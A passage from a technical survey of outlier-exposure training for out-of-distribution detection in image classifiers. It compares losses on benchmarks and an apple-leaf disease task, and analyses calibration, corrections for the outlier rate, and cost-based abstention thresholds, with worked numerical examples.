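| Reject class | 22.6 / 14.4 / 93.8% | 30.5 / 51.1 / 76.0% | 51.6 / 34.3 / 86.3% |
| AOE, joint training | 17.4 / 10.6 / 94.8% | 30.1 / 46.1 / 76.9% | 50.8 / 33.1 / 86.5% |

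On ImageNet-200, the uniform-target loss barely changed far-OOD detection, with an FPR95 of 35.2% against 35.4% for the plain classifier. LogitNorm and T2FNorm both reached about 25% without training on outliers. The plain classifier had a far-OOD AUROC of 90.1%, and every method in the study that trained on outliers scored lower, between 88.2% and 89.8%.

Training on outliers appears to help much more with near-OOD images on the CIFAR datasets, where the uniform-target loss cut FPR95 by 24 to 28 percentage points. Given the OpenImages results, however, much of this gain may come from recognizing the source of the images. Half of the near-OOD test sets consist of Tiny ImageNet photographs, which come from the same source as the training outliers, though from different classes. If the CIFAR-100 network rejected all of these photographs, it could accept 61% of CIFAR-10 images and its FPR95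 would still average 30.7%.

AOE had a lower FPR95 than the uniform-target loss in all six comparisons, but the size of its advantage depended on the network. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 by 8.7 points with ResNet-18, 2.1 with DenseNet and 1.3 with a Wide ResNet. Replacing ResNet-18 with the Wide ResNet under the uniform-target loss lowered FPR95 from 54.8% to 36.3%. Changing the network made a bigger difference than changing the loss, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between papers that use different networks.

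### Apple leaves

*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* makes the comparison on a practical problem with less data. The classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. It learned from 8,527 photographs of apple leaves to label each leaf as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The outliers were 1,600 photographs from ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because ImageNet classifiers confidently mislabel them.

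The table gives balanced accuracy (the mean of the five per-class accuracies) and FPR95 on three test sets. The study doesn't state which class its FPR95 treats as positive, so these FPR95 figures are comparable only with one another.

| Training | Balanced accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 93.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Logistic outputs, no outliers | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% |
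| Reject class, logistic outputs | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Uniform-target | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% |
| Energy margin | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% |

The reject class detected outliers almost perfectly. The study sets this result aside as an approximate upper bound because the method uses labeled outliers. That reasoning is weak, because the uniform-target and energy-margin networks were trained on the same 1,600 images, also with the outliers labeled.

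The better reason for caution is that the training differed in other ways. The reject-class network started again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two fine-tuned the finished leaf classifier. It also used a separate logistic output for each class instead of a softmax, and that change alone improved detection even without training on outliers. The task may also suit a reject class, because leaf photographs look so much alike that a network can probably learn to tell leaves from other images with a small set of outliers.

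The plain baseline's result is also uncertain. The study's table gives its AUROC on flowers as 0.415, but the text gives 0.58, which is close to 1 − 0.415, so one of the two calculations may have used a reversed score.

### Conflicting verdicts on the reject class

Hendrycks's and Lee's groups found reject classes less effective than uniform targets, but Thulasidasan and colleagues found reject classes very effective, and the leaf study found them almost perfect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* is the least favorable, concluding that a reject class works only when the training outliers closely resemble the test outliers.

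Its evidence comes from a ResNet-18 with two known classes from CIFAR-100, keyboards and porcupines, and a reject class trained on cups and skyscrapers. The network rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the reject class.

This is a severe test, because the two kinds of training outlier, cups and skyscrapers, can't represent everything that is neither a keyboard nor a porcupine. The experiment also didn't include a uniform-target network trained on the same outliers, so we can't attribute the failure to the reject class itself. Other losses may well have failed on the hamsters too.

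The larger experiments show the same effect in a milder form. Even with the variety of OpenImages, the s_1 score accepted most CIFAR-100 images, because they looked more like the known classes than like the outliers. With s_1, the method will therefore look weak in tests on near-OOD images and strong in tests on house numbers.

The disagreement over reject classes and uniform targets largely disappears when researchers train both the same way. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments, the average FPR95 over the five combinations was 19.3% for a reject class with s_1, 19.6% with s_2 and 19.5% for uniform targets. On OpenOOD v1.5, the reject class had the lower FPR95 in four of six comparisons, usually by a small amount. The early negative results for the reject class probably reflect the training methods or outliers used more than a general weakness of the loss.

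### A loss on the features

All the losses so far, apart from the objectosphere loss, act only on the network's outputs. In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that this neglects much of the information in the feature vector. Their method, RecOE, learns one set of directions in feature space that describes ID images well and another that describes outliers well.

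The method scales each feature vector to length 1 and subtracts an average vector. It then projects the result onto each set of directions and measures the squared length of what the projection leaves out. Call these reconstruction errors e_in and e_out. The loss is

ID input: e_in + max(0, m − e_out)

outlier: e_out + max(0, m − e_in)

plus the usual classification loss and a small penalty for overlap between the two sets. The score is e_out − e_in, which is high for familiar inputs.

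Suppose a vector is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) after these steps, the ID set contains only the first axis, and the outlier set contains only the second. Then e_in is 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10 and e_out is 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37. The score is 0.37 − 0.10 = 0.27, so the input looks in-distribution.

The table compares RecOE with the two standard output losses. The CIFAR-10 network was a Wide ResNet trained with Tiny ImageNet outliers, and the ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained with outliers from a larger version of ImageNet.

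| Training | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, MSP | 52.2% | 94.8% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Uniform-target | 13.8% | 94.5% | 61.9% | 75.9% |
| Energy margin | 18.2% | 94.5% | 66.9% | 74.2% |
| RecOE | 4.4% | 94.7% | 36.3% | 75.7% |

These are large improvements with almost no loss of accuracy, although about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 gain over uniform targets came from one test set, Places365. The CIFAR-10 figures for the two output losses come from an earlier paper, while Shen and colleagues ran the ImageNet comparisons themselves. On both datasets the energy margin did worse than uniform targets, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found.

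The comparison changes the score along with the loss, and the score seems to account for much of the gain. In one ImageNet experiment, Shen and colleagues left the plain classifier unchanged and trained only the two sets of directions. This gave an FPR95 of 46.8%, about three fifths of the way from the result with uniform targets to that of the full method. A feature-based score that uses no outliers reached 48.6%. The plain network's features therefore contained much of the information that MSP misses.

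RecOE also has a weakness when the outliers come from the same source as the ID data. With 100 ImageNet classes as the known classes and 800 others as outliers, it rejected more outliers at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs (FPR95 fell from 69.2% to 63.6%), but it ranked inputs worse overall (AUROC fell from 85.8% to 80.8%).

The paper's ImageNet setting of m = 5 looks like a mistake. Each scaled vector has length 1 and the average can't be longer than that, so a reconstruction error can't exceed 4. The margin therefore never takes effect, and the loss always pushes for larger errors.

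### When outliers help or hurt accuracy

Hendrycks and colleagues' plain CIFAR-10 network mislabeled 5.16% of test images. The error rate was 5.27% after fine-tuning with outliers and 4.26% for a network trained with outliers from the start.

Training on outliers could plausibly improve in-distribution accuracy because every training image shapes the features that all the network's outputs share. A network may have to learn more about dogs to tell them from thousands of other things than to tell them from cats. Outliers included from the start of training can influence features as they form, while brief fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing features.

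Bitterwolf and colleagues provide direct evidence that training on outliers changes the features. In their separate-output network, this training can affect the class outputs only through the shared features. Yet the MSP of those outputs detected outliers much better than the plain classifier's MSP on CIFAR-10, with an average FPR95 of 29.3% against 53.0%. On CIFAR-100 the averages were almost equal, but only because the separate-output network accepted 97.7% of uniform noise images. On the other five test sets, it averaged 61.1%, against 76.6% for the plain classifier.

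Features that separate outliers better don't always give higher classification accuracy. In the leaf study, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, one outlier score was based on the distance to the nearest training images in feature space. After energy-margin fine-tuning, its AUROC on flowers rose from 0.81 to 0.98, but balanced accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.3%.

Training on outliers from the start doesn't guarantee better accuracy either. The OpenOOD networks trained for the full 100 passes, and uniform targets still lowered their accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points. A reject class lowered it by 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, but only 0.1 on ImageNet-200. The benefit may depend on how varied the outliers are and how much the plain network still has to learn.

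With little ID data, the outlier loss can overwhelm the classification loss. In the leaf study, training from the start with uniform targets did not converge stably. When λ and the learning rate were both high, the network drifted toward uniform predictions on leaves too. Fine-tuning worked only with a lower learning rate and a warm-up period for classification. The constrained method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, which is designed to protect accuracy, lost 20% of its validation accuracy in early runs because the penalty weights grew out of control.

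Training on deliberately difficult outliers can also lower ID accuracy. Wan and colleagues tested DOE, which transforms outliers to make them harder for the current network. On ImageNet-200, its ID accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 86.4% for the plain classifier, and its near-OOD FPR95 was still worse than that of ordinary uniform targets.

Training on outliers probably did not cause the largest apparent gain in accuracy. In ImageNet experiments by Shen and colleagues, accuracy rose from 68.7% to about 76% after fine-tuning with uniform targets or RecOE, but they did not fine-tune any network in the same way without outliers. Retraining only the final layer, with the ordinary classification loss on ID images, was enough to raise accuracy to 71.1%.

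### Accuracy on altered images

Testing on data from the same source as the training data can miss another drawback, because a classifier in use is also exposed to covariate shift, a change in how images look that doesn't change their correct labels.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* measured this drop in accuracy for the uniform-target loss. It trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from the 597 ImageNet classes, at λ = 0.5. It then tested them on images of the same kinds of object from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. Outlier training cut accuracy by over 10% across these datasets, averaged over three runs. It improved detection on most OOD test sets, but not on MNIST digits.

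The ideal analysis doesn't predict this loss of accuracy, because shrinking the differences between class probabilities doesn't change the top class. But a real network makes small errors, which matter more when the differences are small. Suppose an altered photograph has a 5% probability of being ID and, if it is ID, a probability of 0.80 of being a dog and 0.20 of being a cat. The ideal prediction gives dog a probability only 0.03 higher than cat, so a slight error could make cat the top class.

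The choice of outliers may have made the damage worse. STL-10 and part of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as do the outliers. A network that learns to associate the look of shrunken ImageNet photographs with outliers will also become uncertain about ImageNet photographs of dogs. This can't fully explain the damage, because the corrupted images came from CIFAR-10.

The study also reports a significant drop in ordinary ID accuracy. Wan and colleagues found a drop of only 0.4 percentage points with the same architecture, outliers and benchmark. The damage under covariate shift is therefore easy to miss in standard results. The experiment tested only uniform targets, so it is also unknown whether the other losses cause as much damage. A reject class might do less harm if the classifier predicts the known class with the largest logit, because that loss doesn't require the known-class logits to be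 equal. But a detector that relies on the reject probability could still reject the altered images.

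## Calibration of the trained classifier

A classifier can detect outliers well and label ID images accurately but still assign the wrong confidence to its predictions. The size of this error depends on whether the test set contains only ID data or also outliers.

*Calibrated Language Model Fine-Tuning for In- and Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) aims for confidence that matches accuracy on ID data and for high uncertainty on OOD data. Hendrycks and colleagues instead want confidence to match accuracy across a mixture of the two, and they count every prediction on an outlier as wrong. With ten classes, a uniform prediction on an outlier has a confidence of 0.10, the lowest softmax allows. This meets the 2020 paper's goal for OOD data, but it is still too high by the second standard because the prediction has no chance of being right.

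### One prediction in two settings

Suppose a ten-class classifier receives an input that is ID with probability p(i|x) = 0.8, and the most likely class has probability 0.95 if the input is ID. If outliers are as common in use as in training, that class is correct with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. If no outliers occur in use, it is correct with probability 0.95. The table shows the top-class probability that each loss would produce when fully minimized, and how far it is from the probability that the class is correct.

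| Training | Confidence | Error, training mix | Error, ID inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-target | 0.78 | +0.02 | −0.17 |
| Reject class | 0.76 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Energy margin | 0.95 | +0.19 | 0 |

A single confidence score cannot be calibrated in both settings. The uniform-target classifier is nearly calibrated in the first setting and badly underconfident in the second, while the energy-margin classifier is calibrated only in the second.

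### Confidence on a mixture

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the uniform-target loss on such a mixture. They held out some of the training images, trained a classifier on the rest and fine-tuned a copy of it with outliers. They then applied temperature tuning to both networks, a standard correction that divides the logits by a constant T, chosen to maximize the probability of the held-out images' correct labels. The table gives the calibration errors after tuning.

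| ID dataset | Root-mean-square, plain | Root-mean-square, uniform-target | Mean absolute, plain | Mean absolute, uniform-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3% | 4.8% | 10.9% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4% | 9.3% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7% | 8.2% | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0% | 6.9% | 9.0% | 4.8% |

These are large improvements, but the comparison favors outlier training. The test included outliers, while the plain classifier's training and temperature tuning used only ID images.

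The mixture is also uncertain. The paper describes equal numbers of ID images and outliers, but its results fit the ratio used in its detection tests, one outlier to five ID images. The mean absolute error is at least the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. Suppose temperature tuning made the plain CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on ID images equal to its accuracy. In an equal mix, an error of 12.6% would then mean that its average confidence on outliers was at most about 25%.

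That is implausibly low for an ordinary classifier. *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) reports averages of 64% to 82% for a similar network on six sets of outliers, without temperature tuning. If only one input in six was an outlier, the average could be as high as 76% with the same error.

Calibration error has another limitation, which is that it doesn't show whether mistakes receive lower confidence than correct answers. A classifier that is right on 95 of 100 inputs and gives all of them a confidence of 0.95 has a calibration error of zero. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also report a soft F1 score. If the doubt about a prediction is one minus its confidence, then

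soft F1 = 2 · (total doubt on mistakes) / (total doubt on all predictions + number of mistakes)

The classifier in this example scores only 0.05, while one that assigns full confidence to its correct answers and none to its mistakes scores 1. Outlier training raised the score on CIFAR-10 from 39.9% to 69.7%, so the classifier's confidence also became a better indicator of its mistakes.

The paper's appendix gives another pair of calibration errors for CIFAR-10, 9.50% after fine-tuning and 6.15% after training with outliers from the start. Both match the FPR95 figures in the same paragraph, so they are probably a copying mistake.

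### The floor on confidence

A K-class softmax can't produce a confidence below 1/K. Its predictions on outliers are therefore overconfident by at least 0.01 with 100 classes, 0.10 with ten, and 0.50 with two, as in a classifier that labels movie reviews as positive or negative.

Hendrycks and colleagues remove the floor by rescaling the confidence after training:

rescaled confidence = (MSP − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

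This rescaling maps confidences between 1/K and 1 onto the range from 0 to 1. In the worked example, it changes the uniform-target classifier's confidence from 0.78 to 0.756, close to the true 0.76 for the training mix. In general, a fully trained classifier's confidence on that mix is too high by (1 − p(i|x))/K before rescaling and too low by p(i|x) · (1 − c_max)/(K − 1) afterwards, where c_max is the largest class probability if the input is ID.

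The second error can be serious when there are few classes and ID inputs are ambiguous. If a movie review is certainly ID but equally likely to be positive or negative, rescaling lowers the confidence to zero, although the classifier would be right half the time.

Rescaling lowered the outlier-trained network's root-mean-square error from 9.3% to 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.8% to 3.0% on SVHN. It made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet, where the floor is close to zero. The plain CIFAR-10 classifier improved only from 19.4% to 17.8%, because its confidence on outliers was usually far above the floor.

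A reject class avoids the floor on confidence because the extra output can receive nearly all the probability. On images of random pixels, Kristiadi and colleagues measured an average confidence of 10.3% for a CIFAR-10 network trained with the uniform-target loss and 0.0% for one with a reject class.

*Energy-Based Open-World Uncertainty Modeling for Confidence Calibration* (2021) adds an extra output to improve calibration. Its training objective makes that output's probability high where training data are rare, which lowers confidence in the known classes there.

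### Correcting for a different outlier rate

The probability a classifier assigns to a reject class reflects the share of outliers in its training data. If an engineer trained the classifier on equal numbers of ID images and outliers, then used it where only 1% of inputs are outliers, the reject probability would be too high and the confidence in the known classes too low.

Bayes' rule provides a correction. The odds that an input is ID, p(i|x)/(1 − p(i|x)), equal the density ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) divided by λ, the ratio of outliers to ID inputs. If outliers become rarer but still look like those in training, only λ changes, so

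new odds = old odds × λ_train / λ_use

Training with equal shares of inliers and outliers gives λ_train = 1, and an outlier rate of 1% in use gives λ_use = 0.01/0.99 = 1/99. The correction therefore multiplies the odds that an input is an inlier by 99. An input with p(i|x) = 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which rise to 148.5, so the corrected p(i|x) is 148.5/149.5, or about 0.993. If c_max is 0.95, the confidence rises from 0.57 to 0.94.

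The engineer can make this correction by adding log(λ_use/λ_train) to the reject logit before applying softmax, which in this example means subtracting 4.60. For a separate ID-versus-outlier output, the logit needs to increase by 4.60 instead.

For inputs near the boundary, the result depends heavily on the assumed outlier rate. If 10% of inputs were outliers, the same p(i|x) of 0.6 would become 0.931, and the probability that the input is an outlier would be about ten times as high. The correction also fails if the new outliers look different from those used in training, because the density ratio would then be wrong.

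Uniform-target predictions are harder to correct because the smallest class probability gives only a lower bound on p(i|x). In the worked example, if the remaining class probability of 0.05 is spread evenly over the other nine classes, the bound is 0.756, while the true value is 0.8. Using the bound as the estimate would wrongly imply that the input, if ID, is certain to belong to the top class.

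### Calibration on ID images alone

In the worked example, uniform targets make a classifier underconfident when no outliers occur. This may not happen on real ID images, because a network can often tell them from the training outliers and give them a p(i|x) close to 1.

Kristiadi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They trained networks with the uniform-target loss from the start, using small ImageNet images as outliers, and compared them with plain networks on ID test images. The last two columns show the reported expected calibration error (ECE), which is normally the mean absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions, weighted by group size.

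| ID dataset | Confidence / accuracy, plain | Confidence / accuracy, uniform-target | ECE, plain | ECE, uniform-target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% / 99.4% | 99.4% / 99.4% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 96.1% / 92.4% | 96.0% / 92.3% | 13.9% | 12.1% |
| SVHN | 98.6% / 97.4% | 98.6% / 97.4% | 8.9% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.7% / 94.8% | 96.9% / 94.6% | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.7% / 76.7% | 85.1% / 76.7% | 14.3% | 15.0% |

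The reported ECE values are too large to be averages weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, as is standard. The plain MNIST network's average confidence is 0.9 points below 100% and its accuracy is 0.6 points below, so its ECE can't exceed the sum of the two, 1.5%. The paper reports 6.4%. The calculation may have given bins with few predictions too much weight. The figures are at best a rough guide to which network is better calibrated.

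The gap between average confidence and accuracy is more informative. It changed by at most 0.4 percentage points, and the networks that were overconfident before outlier training stayed overconfident. Wan and colleagues argue that uniform targets soften predictions on outliers too much, but these results show no sign that the softening spreads to ID images. Calibration may still have changed, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the averages.

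On text, by contrast, training with outliers lowered the reported ECE from 20.8% to 13.0% on movie reviews and from 17.2% to 9.4% on questions sorted by type. However, accuracy on the questions also fell substantially, from 76.0% to 68.8%.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the reject class only in ensembles and Bayesian networks, which average predictions over many plausible sets of weights. The average confidence of one Bayesian method exceeded its accuracy by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 points on CIFAR-100. Adding a reject class reduced these gaps to 0.9 and 4.1 points, but also lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 0.4 points. In an ensemble of five ordinary networks, it raised ECE from 4.5% to 4.8% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 1.9% to 1.7% on CIFAR-100. These small, mixed effects suggest that a reject class does little harm to ID calibration, but there appears to be no measurement on a single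 ordinary network.

### Adding calibration to the loss

*Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection* addresses ID confidence directly. Besides its outlier term, the loss includes

λ_1 · (A − C)²

where A is the network's accuracy on the training images and C is its average confidence on them. The first stage of training uses only the ordinary classification loss, and A then stays fixed during fine-tuning.

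The method lowered both ECE and the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any group of predictions, on CIFAR-100 and on movie reviews. But the test used only 1,000 examples from each dataset. The only baseline was a plain classifier, so the results can't separate the effect of the confidence term from that of the outliers.

The term raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.3% with the outlier term alone to 73.1% with both terms. The plain network's accuracy was 75.7%.

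Matching average confidence to accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Suppose half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.98 and half have 0.78, and both halves are right 88% of the time. The average confidence is also 0.88, so the penalty is zero, although every confidence is off by 0.10. Accuracy is usually higher on training images than on new ones, so a network that meets the target in training can still be overconfident in use.

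### When ID images change in appearance

Blurred or noisy ID images make up a third population, since they have correct labels but may look like outliers. Kristiadi and colleagues tested calibration on CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of corruption, and the network trained with uniform targets was better calibrated than the plain one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier training lowers accuracy on altered images. Both results can hold, because a less accurate classifier is still calibrated if its confidence falls by the same amount.

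The reject class did worse than the other ways of training on outliers in this test, even though it was the best at detection. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that corrupted images resemble outliers, so the reject output takes probability away from the correct class. They propose measuring calibration only on images with a low reject probability, but this would leave out many of the images that cause the problem.

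Another option is to rescale the known-class probabilities so that they sum to one. If a blurred image of a dog receives 0.45 for dog, 0.05 for cat and 0.50 for the reject class, the rescaled confidence in dog is 0.90. The engineer has to choose between the two values for dog, since 0.90 is appropriate if the input is known to be ID and 0.45 is appropriate for the training mix.

### Energy margins and feature length

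In practice, the energy-margin penalty on ID images could make a classifier overconfident, although in theory energy-margin training leaves the class probabilities unchanged and so should not affect calibration on ID data. For an image with logits (4, 1, 0), a margin m_in of −23 and a penalty weight of 0.1, one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone changes the logits to (7.55, 1.18, 0.06) and raises the confidence from 0.936 to 0.998, whether or not the top class is correct. If the top class is wrong, the classification loss counteracts this change, but its gradient at this point is much smaller.

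Energy is not a probability. Liu and colleagues show that energy scores are spread more smoothly than MSP scores, which bunch into a spike for ID images, but a smooth distribution doesn't make a score calibrated.

Bitterwolf and colleagues derived a formula for recovering p(i|x) from an ideal network's energy. The formula can fail on a real network, whose energies can fall outside the margins. With margins of −23 and −5, an energy of −25 would give an impossible probability of 1.11. An engineer could instead fit a logistic function to the energies of held-out ID images and outliers, then correct the result for the outlier rate.

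The objectosphere loss poses a similar risk of overconfidence because it lengthens the feature vectors of ID images, including mislabeled ones. If the final layer has no bias terms and every vector becomes twice as long, a temperature of T = 2 exactly reverses the effect, but no single temperature can do this if some vectors lengthen more than others. The loss also keeps the 1/K floor.

Calibration error after energy-margin or objectosphere training appears to be unmeasured, so it is unknown whether either loss causes overconfidence in practice.

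### Using outliers after training

Outliers can also help with calibration after training. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared several training losses combined with methods that adjust a trained classifier's confidence. On shifted images, adjustment methods that used OOD images gave the best calibration, whatever the training loss. After accounting for the use of OOD images, the study found no significant differences among the adjustment methods.

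After adjustment, losses designed to improve calibration had no consistent advantage over ordinary cross-entropy. This may not hold for losses that train on outliers, but it suggests that an engineer who mainly wants calibrated confidence on altered images should first try adjusting a classifier trained with cross-entropy.

*Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset* (2024) rescales the classifier's confidence on each input according to the input's energy, and uses OOD images to tune the adjustment. Without those images, calibration on corrupted data was somewhat worse, but in many cases it was still better than with the other methods tested. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the energy itself, which an ordinary classifier already provides.

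## Setting an abstention threshold on the learned score

A detector that ranks inputs well still needs a threshold θ before it can refuse any of them. An engineer can choose θ so that the classifier accepts a fixed share of in-distribution validation data, tune it on held-out outliers, or derive it from the penalties assigned to errors and refusals.

### Accepting a fixed share of familiar inputs

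The simplest method, also used to compute FPR95, is to set θ so that 95% of held-out ID validation images pass. This controls how often the classifier refuses familiar inputs, apart from sampling error. With 1,000 validation images, the acceptance rate on new ID images will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. With 100, it may be off by 4 points. The rate can also drift from 95% if familiar inputs start to look different, for example because a new camera lowers their scores.

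Setting the threshold to accept a fixed share of ID images does not guarantee that it will reject most OOD images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with MSP, energy and two similar scores. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, the classifiers accepted over 60% of OOD images on average. These classifiers were not trained on outliers, but those that are have the same problem with near-OOD images.

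*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) proves that a method that learns only from ID data, however much it has, cannot guarantee a nearly optimal abstention rule for every possible kind of outlier, unless it has only one rule to choose from. The same ID data could occur alongside outliers that resemble cats or outliers that resemble trucks, and a good rule for one may be a bad rule for the other.

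### Tuning on held-out outliers

With a validation set that contains outliers, an engineer can limit both kinds of error. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) formalizes this as a search for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on accepted ID inputs, while accepting at least a given share of ID inputs and at most a given share of outliers.

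Some detectors can't meet limits on both ID and outlier acceptance at any threshold. The paper illustrates this with one-dimensional data from three overlapping classes, where the outliers cluster at the center of one class. A detector must accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of outliers. Every method uses the same ideal classifier and differs only in its score.

| Score | AUROC | Error rate on accepted ID inputs |
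|---|---|---|
| Density ratio, outliers to ID | 88% | 15.7% |
| Probability of a mistake | 76% | cannot meet the limits |
| Fixed weighted sum of the two | 86% | 14.3% |
| Weighted sum with a tuned weight | 88% | 13.3% |

The density ratio ties for the highest AUROC but has the highest error rate among the scores that meet the limits, because it does not measure how likely the classifier is to label an accepted input correctly.

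An engineer who knows how common outliers are can instead limit the share of accepted inputs that are outliers. That limit holds only at the assumed rate. Suppose a threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and 10% of outliers. Then 98.8% of accepted inputs are ID if outliers make up 10% of all inputs, but only 90.5% are if outliers make up half.

Outliers from the training collection are a poor choice for tuning the threshold, even if they were held out of training. The network may reject nearly all of them, which would make a looser threshold seem safe. The engineer would learn more from a different collection, preferably one that resembles the known classes.

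### The thresholds that each loss seems to supply

With a reject class, the apparent threshold is to abstain when the reject output has the highest probability. This differs from abstaining when p(i|x) is below 0.5. Suppose a network with three known classes outputs (0.3, 0.3, 0, 0.4), where the last number is the reject probability. The network abstains because the reject class ranks first, even though the input's probability of being ID is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.6.

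In general, the reject class ranks first when 1 − p(i|x) exceeds p(i|x) · c_max, where c_max is the largest class probability if the input is ID. The network therefore abstains when

p(i|x) < 1 / (1 + c_max)

The cutoff for p(i|x) is 0.5 if the class is certain, 0.67 if two classes are equally likely, and 0.91 if ten are. In the example, c_max is 0.5, so the cutoff is 0.67 and a p(i|x) of 0.6 is too low.

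This rule maximizes accuracy over all K+1 labels. It is also the best rule if refusing an ID input is as bad as mislabeling it and refusing an outlier does no harm. In the example, answering has a 0.7 chance of being wrong, and abstaining has a 0.6 chance of refusing an ID input. But in many applications a refusal only sends the input to a person, which is less harmful than a mistake, so the classifier should abstain more often than this rule does.

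With energy margins, one candidate threshold is the midpoint between them. For margins of −23 and −5, the midpoint is −14, which corresponds to p(i|x) = 0.5 in an equal mix of ID inputs and outliers. If only 1% of inputs in deployment are outliers, an input at −14 is almost certainly ID, and the energy at which the two are equally likely moves to about −5.2. The midpoint is at best a starting value, because a real network's energies may not follow the ideal relation to p(i|x) at all.

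The length term of the objectosphere loss has a similar midpoint at ξ/2, although the rest of that loss also affects length.

Uniform targets set the ideal MSP for outliers at 1/K, its minimum, but don't determine how far above that to put the threshold. With ten classes, an input with p(i|x) = 0.5 has an ideal MSP of 0.55 if its class is certain, 0.30 if two classes are equally likely and 0.10 if all ten are. No threshold on MSP is therefore equivalent to a threshold on p(i|x).

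### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs c. Any answer to an outlier counts as wrong. The score s_2 is the probability that the predicted class is correct, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − s_2. The classifier should answer when this is no more than c, which means when

s_2 ≥ 1 − c

If having a person check an image costs a fifth as much as a mistake, c is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8. An input with p(i|x) = 0.8 and c_max = 0.95 has an s_2 of 0.76, so the classifier should pass it to the person. At c = 0.3, the threshold is 0.7 and the classifier should answer.

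Without outliers, s_2 equals the largest class probability and the formula becomes Chow's rule, a standard result on classifiers that can abstain. Setting the threshold requires no validation data, but s_2 must be an accurate probability, corrected for how common outliers are in deployment.

Applying the same threshold to MSP after uniform-target training accepts too many inputs, because MSP can't fall below 1/K, where K is the number of classes. The effect is small with many classes, but with two classes a threshold of 0.5 would accept even the most obvious outliers.

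### When answering an outlier costs more than a mistake

An answer to an outlier may do more damage than an ordinary mistake. A classifier of skin conditions that confuses two mild rashes has made a smaller error than one that labels an unknown tumor as a rash. If answering an outlier costs w, the expected cost of answering becomes

p(i|x) · (1 − c_max) + (1 − p(i|x)) · w

The table compares two photographs. The first is almost certainly ID but ambiguous between classes. The second has a clear best class but might be an outlier.

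| | Ambiguous | Possibly an outlier |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being ID | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Largest class probability if ID | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| s_2 | 0.792 | 0.833 |
| Expected cost of answering, w = 1 | 0.208 | 0.167 |
| Expected cost of answering, w = 5 | 0.248 | 0.767 |

A person who has time to check only one photograph should check the ambiguous one when w is 1 and the possible outlier when w is 5. Because the best ranking depends on w, no fixed score works for every value of w. The rule requires p(i|x) and the class probabilities as separate inputs.

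In the 2023 paper, Franc and colleagues also allow refusing an ID input and refusing an outlier to have different costs. They prove that the best rule is to answer when

r(x) + μ · g(x) ≤ cost of refusing an ID input

where r(x) = 1 − c_max is the probability of a mistake if the input is ID, and g(x) = p(x|o)/p(x|i) is the density ratio. The weight μ is the extra cost of answering an outlier instead of refusing it, multiplied by the ratio of outliers to ID inputs in use.

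Narasimhan and colleagues discuss a rule of the same form, which they describe as a confidence threshold that changes from input to input. If refusing an ID input costs 0.2 and μ is 0.5, the classifier should answer an input that could not be an outlier only when c_max is at least 0.8. If g is 0.2, c_max must be at least 0.9. If g is above 0.4, the classifier should refuse regardless of c_max.

An ordinary classifier's confidence can be misleadingly high when outliers come from a class that was missing from training. Suppose an input seen after training has probability 0.3 of being a dog, 0.1 of being a cat and 0.6 of belonging to the missing class. A classifier trained only on dogs and cats divides the first two probabilities by their sum and gives 0.75 for dog. The more likely the missing class is, the more this division inflates the confidence.

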